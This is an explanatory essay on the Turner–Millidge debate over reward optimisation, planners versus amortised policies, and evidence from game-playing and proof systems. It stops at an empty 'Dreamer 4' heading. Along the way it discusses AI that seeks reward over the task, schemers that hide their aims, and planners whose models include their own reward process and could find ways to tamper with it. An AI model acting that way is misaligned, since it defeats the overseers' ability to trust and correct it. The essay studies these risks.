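# Has direct reward optimisation succeeded at scale, and will model-based agents trained for agency become the main source of AI risk?

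## The question and the terms it depends on

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program by scoring what it does. The score is a number called the reward, and training adjusts the program so that behaviour which earned a high reward becomes more likely. Researchers have trained game-playing programs and robots this way, and AI companies now use it on large language models, the networks behind chatbots. Because training pushes reward upwards, some writers on AI safety concluded that the trained system would itself seek reward, and might do great harm to get it. Others think this confuses the training procedure with the system it produces.

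The disagreement is partly about what a system computes when it acts. A program that searches for the highest-scoring action can choose one it has never taken before, while a program that reproduces what worked in training will mostly stay close to its past behaviour. In a short exchange in 2024, two researchers discussed which kind future AI will be and which kind is more dangerous.

### The exchange of March 2024

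On 5 March 2024 Alex Turner, who wrote his doctorate on RL theory, posted the essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner 2024) to LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate on AI risk. The essay criticised several standard arguments for existential risk, meaning human extinction or a loss of similar size. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written in *Superintelligence* (2014) that RL methods typically create "a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal". Turner called this nonsense. He said that in modern methods reward controls how strongly each piece of experience changes the network, and he denied that anyone had yet used RL to train a system that intentionally sought reward.

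Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, commented on the essay the same day. He accepted Turner's account of the common training methods, but pointed out that people can also build systems that optimise reward directly. His examples were AIXI (a theoretical agent, described below), tree search, in which a program explores possible sequences of moves before picking one, and AlphaGo-style Go programs, which combine tree search with trained neural networks. He expected AI to evolve in this direction and thought that "most of the danger lies" there, rather than in simply scaling up pretrained generative models, which are networks trained to predict large amounts of existing text, images or video.

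Turner agreed with much of this but objected that direct optimisation "has not worked - at scale - in the past". He asked Millidge whether he expected that to change, and why.

Another conversation in the same thread bears on the part of Millidge's claim about danger. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, noticed that Turner's essay left out one kind of training. In it, developers take a generally capable system that reasons at length internally and train it for a very long time on varied tasks, scoring it by outcomes, until it learns to pursue outcomes in all sorts of circumstances. Greenblatt asked whether this would be a serious threat if it turned out to be the best way to make powerful AI. Turner thought that developers who did this might be making a serious mistake. "You train for agency, you might well get agency", he wrote, and he saw a chance that it would be broadly scoped.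 Agency here means the capacity to pursue outcomes over many steps by planning and adapting. A broadly scoped goal extends beyond the assigned task, over long times, many settings or large amounts of resources. Turner added that such training is more dangerous than pretraining a language model, but he did not find it obvious that it leads to catastrophe by default.

The two men were closer than the quotations suggest. Turner had said in his disclaimers that he was not covering deliberate training for agency. He was arguing against the idea that developers could keep enlarging networks, add a little tuning on human preferences, and end up with a schemer, a system that hides its own aims while it behaves well. The first danger he listed was that people would turn AIs into agentic systems and instruct them to carry out large projects. He also listed competitive pressure to automate economic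 decisions, misuse by states, and the concentration of power and wealth in opaque automated systems and their owners. Both men worried about agency, but they disagreed about whether direct optimisation of reward is the likely way to produce it.

How much RL would matter was also uncertain then. One participant argued that imitating humans would remain the most efficient way for AI to gain new abilities until it was nearly at human level, so heavy use of RL might begin only after AI had automated much of safety research. Greenblatt made what he called a wild guess that RL on code multiplied the effective computing power of the best models of early 2024 by two or three.

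### Policies, pretraining and world models

A policy is a trained system's rule for choosing an action or output from what it observes. For a chess program, the observation is the board and the output is a move. For a language model, the observation is the text so far and the output is probabilities for the next fragment of text. The term leaves open whether the system plans or wants anything.

Most of a language model's early training is pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the network to predict each next fragment of a huge body of existing text. The right answer is whatever the human author wrote, so pretraining is a form of imitation learning. RL is useful where nobody has a correct answer to copy but a person or program can score the result. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a model of human preferences. On coding tasks, it can come from running the code.

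Turner wrote of "light RLHF" in his essay, and participants in the thread struggled to define "light". One proposed that it meant tuning that steers a model without teaching it anything qualitatively new, but doubted that this was a clean category. In March 2024 that participant was already unsure whether the definition fit the training of GPT-4 or Claude 3, which probably included a fair amount of outcome-scored RL on code.

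A world model predicts how the environment will change after an action. Sometimes a programmer can write it down, as with the rules of chess, but in most other settings a network has to learn it from experience.

### What reward does during training

The plainest RL method for a neural network is the policy gradient. Ronald Williams published the classic version, REINFORCE, in 1992, and PPO, an algorithm that developers have used widely to tune language models, is a refinement of it. The update is:

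gradient = E[(R − b) ∇ log π(a|s)]

Here s is the situation, a is the action the policy took, and π(a|s) is the probability the policy gave to that action. R is the reward that followed. The baseline b is a reference level, often the average reward, with which R is compared. The term ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction to move the network's parameters to make this action more probable in this situation. E is the average over many attempts. Training moves the parameters a small step along the gradient, collects new attempts, and repeats.

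For example, a policy might have one adjustable parameter, z, and two actions, left and right. It goes left with probability 1/(1 + e^−z), so at z = 0 each action has probability 0.5. For the action "left", the direction term equals one minus the probability of left, which here is also 0.5. In this example the policy goes left, the baseline is 0, and the step size is 1, which is far too large for real training but easy to follow.

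- A reward of 1 moves z to 0.5, and the probability of left rises from 50% to about 62%.
- A reward of 3 moves z to 1.5, and the probability rises to about 82%.
- A reward of −1 moves z to −0.5, and the probability falls to about 38%.

The direction term was 0.5 in every case. The reward only scaled it and, in the last case, flipped its sign. If the baseline had been 1, a reward of 1 would have changed nothing.

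The finished policy contains z and no record of R. When it acts, it computes one probability and draws from it. If someone disconnects the reward after the first update above, the policy still chooses left 62% of the time. This is the main technical point in Turner's complaint about Bostrom, and it describes the update correctly apart from one simplification, which Turner notes in a footnote. PPO scales each step by the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action was than the policy's usual result, counting later rewards. Reward affects the update through that estimate.

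The equation does not settle what the trained network computes, though. Suppose left always earns 1 and right always earns 0. While the policy is still a coin toss, the average update is 0.5 × (1 × 0.5) + 0.5 × (0 × −0.5) = 0.25, which is exactly the slope of expected reward with respect to z. Training does therefore climb towards more reward, and "RL maximises reward" is a fair summary of what the training procedure is designed to do. One parameter cannot represent a plan to get reward, but billions of parameters might, and if such a plan arose and earned high scores, the same update would strengthen it. Only experiments on trained systems can show whether this happens.

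A planner makes the same choice quite differently. It has a model that predicts the reward of each action, and it computes

a* = argmax over a of predicted R(s, a)

where argmax means "the option with the highest value". If the model predicts 1 for left and 0 for right, the planner goes left every time, with no practice. Now change the reward so that right pays 3, and give the planner the new reward function. It goes right on its very next move. The trained policy would still go left 62% of the time, and would drift to the right only as further training moved z.

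AIXI is the extreme example of a planner. It is a theoretical agent that weighs every computable account of its environment and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run it. Turner granted that AIXI maximises reward in theory, but thought even its cut-down version was a poor use of computing power.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

Millidge had named these two ways of choosing more than a year before the exchange, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay he wrote as part of the AI safety company Conjecture's research. Direct optimisation means searching at run time for the action that scores best on an objective. Amortised optimisation means doing the optimising during training, so that at run time a network only produces its learned response. The term "amortised" comes from statistics, which took it from accounting, and it fits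 because the large amount of computation done in training is spread over many uses that each need little.

In symbols, with L for a loss (a score to make small), x for the case at hand and y for a possible answer, a direct optimiser solves

y*(x) = argmin over y of L(y, x)

afresh for every x. An amortised optimiser starts from a collection of past cases x₁, x₂, … with good answers y₁, y₂, … and solves a single problem over all of them,

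φ* = argmin over φ of the sum of L(f_φ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where f_φ is a network with parameters φ, and L now measures how far the network's answer is from the stored one. Given a new x, it evaluates f_φ* once and is done. Everything then depends on how well the network generalises from the old cases to the new one.

The hard part is getting good answers for the model to learn from. In labelled data, people supply them, and in pretraining, the next fragment of text is the answer. Reinforcement learning (RL) has no stored answers, so it needs workarounds. One is the policy gradient, which is noisy because a single reward gives little information about which of many actions led to it. Another is to learn estimates of future reward and correct each estimate using the next one.

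Millidge's essay compares what the two kinds of optimiser would do with unlimited computing power. A direct optimiser would find the optimal solution to the problem, while an amortised optimiser would find the best possible statistical estimate of that solution given its data, and those data may be far from the truth. His example is the proposal to ask a future language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. On this subject, the internet of 2022 has only people's guesses about what such a textbook might contain, so a model that predicted that internet perfectly would produce more of the same guesses.

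This is convincing for a fixed collection of text, but less so for RL, because there the system's own attempts generate the data. With more computing power, a developer can run more attempts, which may turn up strategies that no human demonstrated. If the system tries a harmful strategy that scores well, training will reinforce it, and an amortised policy can end up with the behaviour that a planner would have found by search. Keeping such attempts out of training could be as hard as keeping them out of a planner's search. The reassurance is therefore strongest for pretrained models and weakens the more a system learns from its own exploration.

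Millidge argued that this distinction matters for safety. With enough computing power, a direct optimiser can depart without limit from its earlier behaviour, and the designer controls it mainly through the reward function. An amortised system should stay close to its training data, so the designer can also influence it through the choice of data, and sudden jumps in ability are less likely. It also needs far more data, since a purely amortised chess player has to see millions of games, whereas a chess planner needs only the rules and a lot of computing power.

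In his essay, he thought the most likely outcome was a "primarily amortized hybrid architecture" rather than a pure planner, which is surprising given how the 2024 exchange reads. His reasons were that a learned response takes much less computation than planning, and that humans seem to work this way, acting mostly on habit and planning when a problem is new and they have the energy. He described himself as highly uncertain. His comment to Turner is best read with this in mind. The systems he meant resemble AlphaGo, where learned networks guide a search and its results then train the networks. Measured by computation, such a hybrid can be mostly amortised and still depend on search for its most important moves.

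Millidge also allowed that a network trained in the amortised way might learn to search internally, if search is the best way to produce the right answers. He thought the networks of the time were poorly suited to doing this within a single pass from input to output. He was less sure about many passes in a row, where a language model writes text and then reads it back. In a footnote, he called chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, a very basic form of direct optimisation.

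### Why "model-based" does not mean "direct"

RL researchers also use the older terms "model-free" and "model-based". Model-free RL learns a policy, or an estimate of future reward, without a model that predicts the results of actions. Model-based RL uses such a model, either given or learned. Millidge's essay treats model-free RL as roughly amortised and model-based RL as roughly direct. This works well for REINFORCE, which is model-free and amortised, and for a chess planner, which is model-based and direct. It fails when a developer uses a world model only during training. That method is model-based but amortised, because the policy trains on experience generated by the model and then acts at run time without looking ahead.

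The mapping also fails in the other direction, because a program can search for a high score at run time without predicting what any environment would do. For example, it can draw a hundred answers from a language model, score each with a reward model and return the best.

| Set-up | Uses a world model? | Searches at run time? | Kind of optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient on real attempts | No | No | Amortised |
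| Policy trained on imagined experience | In training only | No | Amortised |
| Many answers drawn, best score returned | No | Yes | Direct, on top of an amortised policy |
| Planner with the rules or a learned model | At run time | Yes | Direct |
| Planner guided by learned networks | At run time | Yes | Hybrid |

We therefore need to know which row a success for model-based RL belongs to before counting it as evidence for Millidge's forecast. The word "reward" in the last two rows also needs care. Many planners stop searching after some number of steps and use a learned network to evaluate the position. At that point they are maximising a learned estimate of future reward. Systems differ in how much of the final decision comes from the search and how much from the estimate.

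### Four questions, and what "at scale" would mean

The exchange runs together several questions that can have different answers.

1. Does training on reward work at scale?
2. Does planning against reward at run time work at scale?
3. Do trained systems want reward, in the sense that they choose actions because those actions raise the reward or score, even when this leaves the task undone?
4. Does training for agency give systems broad and dangerous goals?

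Turner's remark about direct optimisation answers the second question. Even great success on the first would not refute it, since a policy can learn from reward without ever planning against it. He disagrees with Bostrom about the third. The fourth does not depend on the third, because a system could learn to pursue money, influence or finished projects very persistently without pursuing its own score. Millidge's claim that most of the danger comes from direct optimisers requires a yes to the second question, something close to a yes to the fourth, and a comparison with other dangers, such as the misuse and the concentration of power on Turner's list.

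Neither Millidge nor Turner defined "at scale". It cannot just mean strong results from a lot of computing power, because Millidge had already called planning extremely effective in narrow, known domains such as board games in his essay, and Turner knew those results. Millidge also wrote that planning had struggled in settings with very many possible actions, chance, hidden information, or continuous movements instead of separate moves. Turner replied that he would call a model-based agent reward-driven if it was effective and most of its optimisation came from the search. He thought the game program AlphaZero did not meet this condition because it stayed extremely good with the search switched off.

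We can say that a method works at scale in a domain if it matches or beats the best alternatives on hard tasks there and keeps improving as developers give it more computing power. For direct optimisation, performance should also drop a lot when the search is removed and only the learned network is left. Each claim of success should state how wide the domain is. A planner that wins at a game with exact rules has worked at scale in that game, but someone can accept that result and still doubt that planning will work in an office, a laboratory or a software company.

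## Planning against a reward in board games and formal proof

Board games are the best evidence that direct optimisation can work at scale. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Its networks had learned partly from records of expert human games. In 2017 *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee. AlphaZero then applied nearly the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

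These programs plan with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position and mostly explores the promising ones.

### How the search chooses a move

AlphaZero's network takes a position and produces two outputs. One is a probability for each move, which serves as a first guess at what to play. The other is a value between −1 and 1, an estimate of whether the player to move will lose or win. Before each move the program runs many simulations (1,600 in AlphaGo Zero's training games, taking about 0.4 seconds), and every simulation goes through the same steps:

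1. Select: start at the current position and follow the highest-scoring move at each point, until the path leaves the tree built so far.
2. Expand: add the new position to the tree, using the rules of the game to work out what it looks like and which moves are legal.
3. Evaluate: run the network on the new position to get its move probabilities and its value. If the game has ended there, the rules give the true result instead.
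4. Back up: return along the path, add one to the visit count of each move on it, and include the new value in each move's average.

The score in the first step is

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value the search has found after this move, and P is the probability the network gives the move. n is the number of times the search has tried this move, and N is the total number of times it has tried any move from this position. The constant c sets how strongly the search favours moves that have a high P but that it has rarely tried.

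Suppose that c is 1.5 and that 100 simulations have passed through the current position.

- Move A has P = 0.7, Q = 0.10 and n = 80. Its score is 0.10 + 1.5 × 0.7 × 10/81, or about 0.23.
- Move B has P = 0.1, Q = 0.30 and n = 19. Its score is 0.30 + 1.5 × 0.1 × 10/20 = 0.375.

The next simulation tries B, even though the network gave A seven times B's probability. If the averages stay the same and the other moves score lower, the next 62 simulations all go to B, which brings it to 81 visits against 80 for A. In a match the program plays the most-visited move, so the search would have changed its move from A, which the network rated most probable, to B.

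The search can correct the network even though most of the values in those averages come from the network itself. During the search, the network evaluates positions several moves later, when a threatened capture has either happened or failed, and such positions are usually easier to judge.

### Training the network on the search's choices

For every position in a self-play game, the program stores two things: π, the share of visits that each move received, and z, the final result of the game. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

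loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The first term moves the value estimate v towards the actual result. The second moves the network's probabilities p towards the search's choices. If B ended the search above with 85% of the visits, training would push its probability from 0.1 towards 0.85. The next search would then start from a better first guess and could look further along the good lines.

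The search therefore supplies the good answers that RL otherwise lacks, and the network learns to reproduce them. The reward, z, trains the value estimate directly but affects the move probabilities only through the search.

The same method worked in other games with few changes. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to train AlphaZero's network. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then the reigning computer chess champion, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained program won 28 games and drew 72. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network directed the search to far fewer moves. It also improved more than Stockfish did when given more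 time per move.

The training method was general, but DeepMind used it to train a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

### Playing with the search switched off

Silver and colleagues measured how much search contributes by testing the largest AlphaGo Zero network with and without it. The network had trained for 40 days on 29 million games. They rated its strength in Elo points, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of the time. The program rated 5,185 with five seconds of search per move, and 3,055 when it simply played the network's first choice of move.

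In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) made similar comparisons in chess. They tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same design, with 400 simulations per move and with none.

| Program | Move probabilities only | Value estimates only | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | not tested | 5,185 |
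| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

The Go and chess ratings come from different pools of players, so they can be compared only within a row. AlphaZero also solved 56% of a set of chess puzzles using only its move probabilities, and about 96% with search.

Ruoss and colleagues built a chess program that plays without searching. They used Stockfish to estimate the winning chances of every legal move in every position from 10 million human games, then trained a transformer (the type of network behind language models) to predict those estimates. To play, the program runs the network on each legal move and picks the one with the highest prediction. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs there.

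That is impressive for a network that never looks a move ahead, but the project still depended on search. The training labels came from Stockfish, a search-based chess engine, and would have taken a single copy about 8,864 days to compute. When several moves all looked certain to win, the finished player could drift from one winning plan to another, and it occasionally drew or lost. The researchers let Stockfish choose among the top moves in those positions, so the player also had some help from search during games.

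Networks have improved since then. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a newer Leela network, BT4, and credits it with grandmaster strength from its move probabilities alone, though in the only match it describes, the network won five games against one human rated above 2100. The best chess programs still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, both with search.

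### Does most of the strength come from the search?

Turner thought AlphaZero failed his test for a "reward-driven" agent, which requires most of the optimisation to come from the search. The Go ratings partly support him. Without search, the AlphaGo Zero network rated 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the program that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 while running its search on 176 graphics processors.

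Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was a very good Go player, but it was almost 700 Elo points weaker than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, so AlphaGo Zero needed the search to surpass the best humans. We can't say what fraction of its 5,185 points comes from the search, because Elo ratings have no natural zero.

Removing the network is just as damaging. At the start of training, AlphaGo Zero already had its full search, but its network was untrained and its play was random. Each part contributes much more when combined with the other, so it is hard to attribute "most of the optimisation" to either.

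The network learned its skill by imitating a search, so switching the search off after training removes only the planning done at that moment and leaves the results of millions of earlier searches in place. Turner's test is therefore a reasonable way to find out what the finished system computes when it acts, but it underestimates how much planning was needed to produce such a capable system. It might also miss some planning in the finished system, since researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside chess networks.

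Stockfish is a better candidate for Turner's condition than AlphaZero. It evaluates positions with a small, specialised network built for speed, and it relies on examining a huge number of them. It is not an RL agent, so it falls outside his exact wording, but it is a direct optimiser and has the higher of the two ratings from 2026.

Turner's broader remark that direct optimisation had not worked at scale is therefore too strong for board games, where performance falls sharply without search and keeps improving with more of it. The remark is easier to defend if "at scale" means across many kinds of task.

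### MuZero: planning with a learned model

AlphaZero's search needs the rules of the game to work out what each move leads to. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced those rules with a learned world model in a program called MuZero. It has three learned functions:

- s₀ = h(observations) turns what the program sees into an internal state, which is a list of numbers.
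- (r, s′) = g(s, a) takes a state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next state.
- (p, v) = f(s) gives move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does.

To consider playing a and then b, MuZero computes s₀, applies g with a, applies g again with b, and evaluates the result with f. It runs the same kind of tree search over these internal states. The states need not look like a board or contain enough information to redraw one. Training only compares the predicted rewards, values and move probabilities with what happened and with what the search recommended, up to five steps ahead. The model can therefore leave out any detail that doesn't affect the choice of action.

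MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also set a new record across 57 Atari video games, where earlier planners had done badly, and beat the best previous model-free program in 42 of them.

MuZero benefited more from extra search in Go than in Atari. In Go, it trained with about 0.1 seconds of search per move but kept getting stronger when given up to 10 seconds. In Atari, extra search helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations, and MuZero still played well with search switched off. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that the learned model was less accurate in Atari, and that by the end of training the network could get most of the benefit of search without searching.

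The researchers also tested what search contributes during training, using the Atari game *Ms. Pacman*. Networks that trained with more simulations per move improved faster. A standard model-free method with a network of the same size learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score. So in Atari search helped mainly during training, while in Go it also helped when choosing moves. The same algorithm would therefore get different results on Turner's test in the two domains.

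MuZero depended on the rules more than its results suggest. It searched without them, but it learned by playing the real game, which supplied the legal moves in the current position and the outcome. Its main Atari run used 20 billion frames of play. Schrittwieser and colleagues also left out games with hidden information, such as poker, and their model made no allowance for chance because it predicted a single next state for each action. Millidge names both chance and hidden information among the conditions that make planning difficult.

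### AlphaProof and the mathematics olympiad

Researchers could apply the same approach to mathematical proof, a much larger domain than Go, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in the formal language Lean. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof treats proving a theorem as a game. A position is an unfinished proof, a move is the next step, and the program wins when Lean verifies the finished proof.

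The tree search needed one change for formal proof. In Go a player needs one good move, but some proof steps create several smaller statements that must all be proved. Induction, for example, requires a proof of the first case and a proof that each case implies the next. According to *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a blog post by the AlphaProof developer Julian Schrittwieser, the search gives such a step the value of its hardest part. If the program estimates a 0.9 chance of proving the first case and a 0.2 chance of proving the other part, the step gets a value of 0.2, because the proof needs both.

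AlphaProof's developers began with a pretrained language model and trained it with AlphaZero's algorithm. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains that another model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof searched for proofs or disproofs of these statements, and each verified proof became training material for the language model. Because Lean checked the proofs, a convincing but invalid argument could not earn a reward.

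At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A companion system for geometry, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, which earned a silver-medal result and was one point below gold.

The conditions were in some ways easier than those for the students. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, while students have two sessions of four and a half hours. The systems solved neither combinatorics problem. During the competition, AlphaProof kept training on variations of the problem it was working on until it found a full solution. This makes it hard to classify as either direct or amortised optimisation, because the program worked on one particular problem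 at run time, as a planner does, but partly by changing its network.

The AlphaProof team published its method in *Nature* in November 2025. In its press summary, Nature Asia (2025) praises AlphaProof's competition mathematics and mentions that the developers saw limitations on other kinds of hard problems.

By then general language models had caught up on olympiad problems. MiniMax's *MaxProof* reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal level on the 2025 olympiad and that DeepSeek-Math-V2 was the first open-source model with that level of ability. MiniMax claims that its own language model, M3, passed the human gold-medal threshold on the same problems and on those of the 2026 USA olympiad. This is a developer's claim about its own product, but it fits a wider pattern in which a specialised planner got close to gold in 2024 and language models surpassed it within about a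 year.

MiniMax trained a second component to judge proofs and used evolutionary search at run time, generating many candidates and repeatedly improving the better ones. This is still a search for a high score, so the result isn't simply a defeat for direct optimisation. The search works on whole proofs, whereas AlphaProof builds a tree of single steps. Developers have also tried tree search on general language models. The olympiad results are therefore evidence against the need for AlphaZero's particular kind of planning more than against run-time search in general. Specialised systems are still better at chess, and *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* describes language models as struggling at the game in 2026.

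### Why these domains suit a planner

Go, chess and Lean have exact rules or a reliable checker, which matters because errors build up over a long plan. If a learned model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all of a 50-step plan right about 61% of the time. At 95% per step, this falls to about 8%. Search can make this worse because it picks the highest estimate among many options, which is often an overestimate. MuZero's results fit this explanation, since its search helped much more in Go than in Atari.

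A system can also make many attempts in board games and formal proof. AlphaGo Zero could play 29 million training games, and its losses cost nothing beyond electricity and chips. A company cannot reorganise itself that many times to find out what works, and a laboratory cannot run every experiment a planner might want to learn from. A good enough simulator would remove this obstacle, but building one for a company or a laboratory is a large part of the problem.

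Finally, the score is clear and matches what the developers want. The rules of Go determine who won, and Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. Even in mathematics, somebody has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, which is one reason the hand translation in 2024 was important. Few people could define a score for good management or good research that would remain sensible after a powerful search had maximised it.

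Because of these limits, we can't learn much about danger from the success of planners in games. AlphaZero searches only legal moves. Its model doesn't include the recorded result or the opponent's computer, so it cannot find a plan to tamper with either, however long it searches. A planner whose model included people, computers and the process that calculates its reward could find such plans.

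## Reinforcement learning and world models in video games and robots

In 2019, reinforcement learning produced programs that could beat professional players at complicated video games. These programs learned a policy from a huge amount of practice and followed it when they played, without using tree search.

### OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five players, each controlling one hero. A match lasts about 45 minutes, and each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a program trained to play the game using PPO. The program played against its latest version in 80% of its training games and against older versions in the rest. Training ran for ten months and used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, where one petaflop/s-day is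 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day.

In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, 2–0. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, often because they were losing, and 29 teams beat it at least once. It played a reduced version of the game, with 17 of the 117 heroes, and hand-written rules made some of its decisions, such as what order to buy items in.

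At each step the network took in the current observation and gave a probability for every available action, and the program sampled one of them. It never simulated what might happen next, but it could still act to gain distant rewards. When Berner and colleagues continued training with more weight on later rewards, the program won more often, up to the longest horizons they tried, six to twelve minutes. Behaviour that brings reward thousands of steps later therefore doesn't require a planner, which matters for Millidge's claim that most of the danger lies in direct optimisers.

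DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, in which players gather resources, build armies and fight over a map that is mostly hidden from them. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained it to imitate people. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025), it learned from 971,000 recorded games by the top 22% of players, then from games by a much stronger group. Imitation alone put AlphaStar above 84% of ranked players.

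AlphaStar then trained with RL for 44 days in a "league" of agents. StarCraft strategies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so an agent that only plays its latest self may keep relearning old strategies. The league kept earlier versions as opponents and included agents trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones. The final AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players. Like OpenAI Five, it chose its actions directly from its network.

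AlphaStar also relied on human games during the RL stage. Vinyals and colleagues penalised it for drifting from the imitation policy, and in some games rewarded it for following a strategy taken from a human player, because random exploration was very unlikely to find new strategies. An agent that had learned to fight with ground units would have to get thousands of actions right before switching to aircraft improved its results, and until then the attempt would lower its score. In a smaller version of the experiment, agents that used human data in all these ways reached a rating of 1,540, compared with 149 for agents that used none. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) also notes that AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league, only when training started from human demonstrations.

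Both programs are strong evidence that training on reward works at scale, at least where developers can run an enormous number of practice games. OpenAI Five succeeded without imitating people, although its developers had to add rewards for actions such as collecting resources because winning was too rare a signal. We can't tell from either program whether planning against reward would have worked.

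### Why planning is harder here

A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so there are about 43,000 possible sequences of three moves. OpenAI Five chose among at least 8,000 actions at a typical step. Three steps cover only 0.4 seconds of play, but allow at least 512 billion sequences. StarCraft II has about 10²⁶ choices at a single step, too many for a planner to list.

Hidden information makes planning even harder. In chess, every piece is visible, but a StarCraft player has to guess what the opponent is building and may need to send a unit to look. To plan well, a program would have to account for many possible hidden situations, how likely each one is, and how its actions would help it tell them apart.

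The third difficulty is compounding model error, which matters more here because matches last for thousands of steps. At 99% accuracy per step, with independent errors, the chance that a learned model gets all of a 100-step plan right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or about 37%. Raising the accuracy to 99.9% per step raises this to about 90%. A full Dota match takes OpenAI Five about 20,000 steps, and to have an even chance of predicting them all, a model could make only one error in about 29,000 steps.

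This calculation is too pessimistic in some ways. Many errors don't affect which action is best, and a planner can take one action, observe the result and plan again. Compounding error therefore limits how far ahead a planner can usefully look more than how long a task it can complete. But some tasks require looking far ahead, because the first steps bring no visible progress.

Search can still help in these games. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) trained StarCraft agents on a fixed collection of human games. One agent was a version of MuZero, which plans with a learned model. Searching over a small sample of the 10²⁶ possible actions improved its play. *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021) also found that run-time search improved results on Atari games for agents trained on a fixed set of recorded games. Millidge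 wrote in his Conjecture essay that planning was catching up with amortised methods, mostly through hybrids of this kind.

### Dreamer: practising inside a learned model

A developer can also use a world model without planning at run time, by letting the policy practise inside it. The best-known example is DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. *Nature* published a version of the work in 2025. DreamerV3 has three networks: a world model, an "actor", which is the policy, and a "critic", which estimates future reward. They train together in a loop:

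1. The actor plays the real game, and the program stores what happened.
2. The world model trains on the stored experience. It compresses each observation into a short list of numbers, and learns to predict the next list, the reward and whether the game will end.
3. Starting from a stored moment, the actor chooses actions and the world model predicts their results, for about 15 steps. None of this happens in the real game.
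4. The critic estimates how much reward would follow after the imagined steps end.
5. Training makes the actor's choices more likely if they led to more reward than the critic expected, and less likely if they led to less.

The last step uses REINFORCE, with the critic's estimate as the baseline. The reward comes from a model's prediction instead of the game, but the update uses it in the same way.

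After training, DreamerV3 plays by sampling from the actor "without lookahead planning", so it is model-based but amortised. One participant in the 2024 discussion thread cited it against Turner as a clear step towards AI that maximises utility. That reasonably describes the training, which optimises a policy against predicted reward, but the trained agent does not do this optimisation when it acts.

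The design also avoids much of the compounding error. Each imagined sequence starts from real experience, and a model that is 99% accurate at each step gets a 15-step sequence right about 86% of the time. At run time the actor responds to real observations, so the model's prediction errors can't build up over a match.

Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 with the same settings on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games and simulated robots. It beat PPO in every group of tasks and outscored MuZero on Atari while using much less computation. Larger versions learned faster and scored higher.

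The most famous test was to find a diamond in Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials and turn them into tools. The world is different in every game, and a player has to make a wooden pickaxe, then a stone one, then an iron one before mining diamonds. Experienced players take about 20 minutes. DreamerV3 received a reward of 1 the first time it obtained each of twelve items on the way, and had no human examples to copy. All ten DreamerV3 agents found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, and each trained on one graphics processor for nine days. An earlier OpenAI agent also found diamonds, but it had learned from human play and used 720 processors for nine days.

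By the end of training, these agents found diamonds in only 0.4% of games. The researchers had also simplified the controls, for example by making blocks easier to break and giving the agents single commands for crafting.

### Dreamer 4

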